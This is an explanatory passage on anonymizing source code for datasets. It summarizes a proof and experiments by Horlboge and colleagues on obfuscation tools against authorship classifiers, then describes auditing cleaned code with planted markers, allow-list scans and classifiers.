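*I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a tool could hide the author of any program without changing what the program does. It defines a program as *k*-anonymous if a classifier has exactly as much confidence in the true author as in at least *k* − 1 others. It proves that no algorithm can make every program *k*-anonymous against every possible classifier.

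The proof works by contradiction. Imagine that such an algorithm exists, and that Maria and a colleague, Tom, each write a program.

1. If the two programs behave identically, the algorithm has to turn them into exactly the same text. Any difference that remained could come only from the authors, and someone could build a classifier that looks for it.
2. If the programs behave differently, the two results must differ, because the algorithm preserves behaviour.
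3. Anyone could therefore find out whether two programs behave identically by applying the algorithm to both and comparing the results. But computer scientists have proved that no method can decide this for all programs, so the algorithm can't exist.

The proof covers only changes that preserve a program's behaviour. If nobody will run the programs, a developer can also make changes that break them. In the extreme case, replacing every program with the same empty file would make them all anonymous but useless as training data. The proof also does not rule out a tool that works on particular programs or against particular classifiers.

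Horlboge and colleagues tested this with C programs by 30 authors who had solved the same eight Code Jam tasks. After the team removed comments and made the layout uniform, two classifiers identified 69 and 75 per cent of the authors. The team then applied two tools that make code hard to understand. Stunnix replaces names and encodes strings and numbers but keeps the program's structure, while Tigress rewrites the whole program.

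| Treatment | Classifiers trained on ordinary code | Classifiers trained on treated code |
|---|---|---|
| Stunnix | 37% and 39% | 63% and 50% |
| Tigress | 3% and 3% | 25% and 12% |
| Tigress, with further clues removed | not reported | 7% and 6% |

Guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so Tigress seemed to give perfect protection until the researchers trained the classifiers on its output. Some of the remaining information was about strings. Tigress hides a string by generating it while the program runs, but it left an empty function for each string, and the size of the generating code reflected the string's length.

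For the last row, the researchers deleted the empty functions and padded every string to a minimum length. They also made all programs include the same standard headers and call every library function in the dataset, and they removed unnecessary details about how the programs called those functions. This brought accuracy close to guessing, but the researchers had been able to examine the two classifiers and remove the clues they used, whereas a developer who publishes a dataset doesn't know what classifiers other people will build.

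### Auditing a cleaned collection

A developer can start an audit by planting markers, which are invented words, at known places in some programs. The developer then compiles these programs, mixes them into the collection and cleans everything in the same way.

| Marker | Where to plant it | What its survival would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `zqkfunction` | a function name | symbols or debug information remain |
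| `zqkfolder` | the source directory | source paths remain |
| `zqkmessage` | an error message | string literals remain |
| `zqkwindow` | UTF-16 interface text | the tool handles only one encoding |
| `zqkstack` | a local array of characters | text remains inside instructions |

The developer searches for the markers before and after cleaning, as in the earlier search for "cannot". If 3,000 markers all disappear and they resemble the real text, the 3 ÷ *n* rule for test runs gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand pieces of text get through.

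Long markers avoid accidental matches. In a trillion random bytes, a given four-letter sequence would occur about 10¹² ÷ 256⁴ ≈ 233 times, while a given eight-letter one would almost certainly not occur.

Markers can't reveal a kind of text that the developer didn't think to plant. If the cleaned code is in text form, a scan can find such text by reporting anything that isn't on a list of allowed items. For Maria's program, the list contains numbered placeholders, the keywords `if` and `return`, numbers and punctuation. The scan therefore also catches user names, abbreviations and Spanish messages, which a search for English words would miss.

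Numbers need a separate check because their bytes can spell words. The scan can split each number into bytes and report the number if every byte is a letter. Of the 256 possible byte values, 52 are unaccented capital or small letters, so the probability that a random eight-byte number will be reported is (52 ÷ 256)⁸, or about 3 in a million. For four-byte numbers it is about 1 in 590, so a large collection would produce many false reports. Raw machine code is harder to audit because any byte may be legitimate, and the scan will report instruction sequences whose bytes read as text, such as "AWAVAUATUSH".

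The developer should also train a classifier to identify each program's author. This requires programs by known authors, preferably solutions to the same tasks, all compiled in the same way. Caliskan and colleagues warn that if the compilation differs, the classifier might detect the compiler instead of the author. The developer should train it on cleaned programs, because the Tigress results show how misleading a classifier trained on ordinary code can be.

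With 20 authors and 180 programs, independent guesses would be right nine times on average, and 15 or more times in less than 5 per cent of audits. If the classifier gets 60 right, the developer should find out which features it used, as Ali and colleagues did. If it relied on leftover file names, a cleaning step has failed. If it relied on loops and calculations, the developer has to leave them in or remove part of what the programs do.

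A score near nine shows only that this classifier failed, so another kind is worth trying. On the programs that Tigress had rewritten, one of Horlboge and colleagues' classifiers identified twice as many authors as the other.
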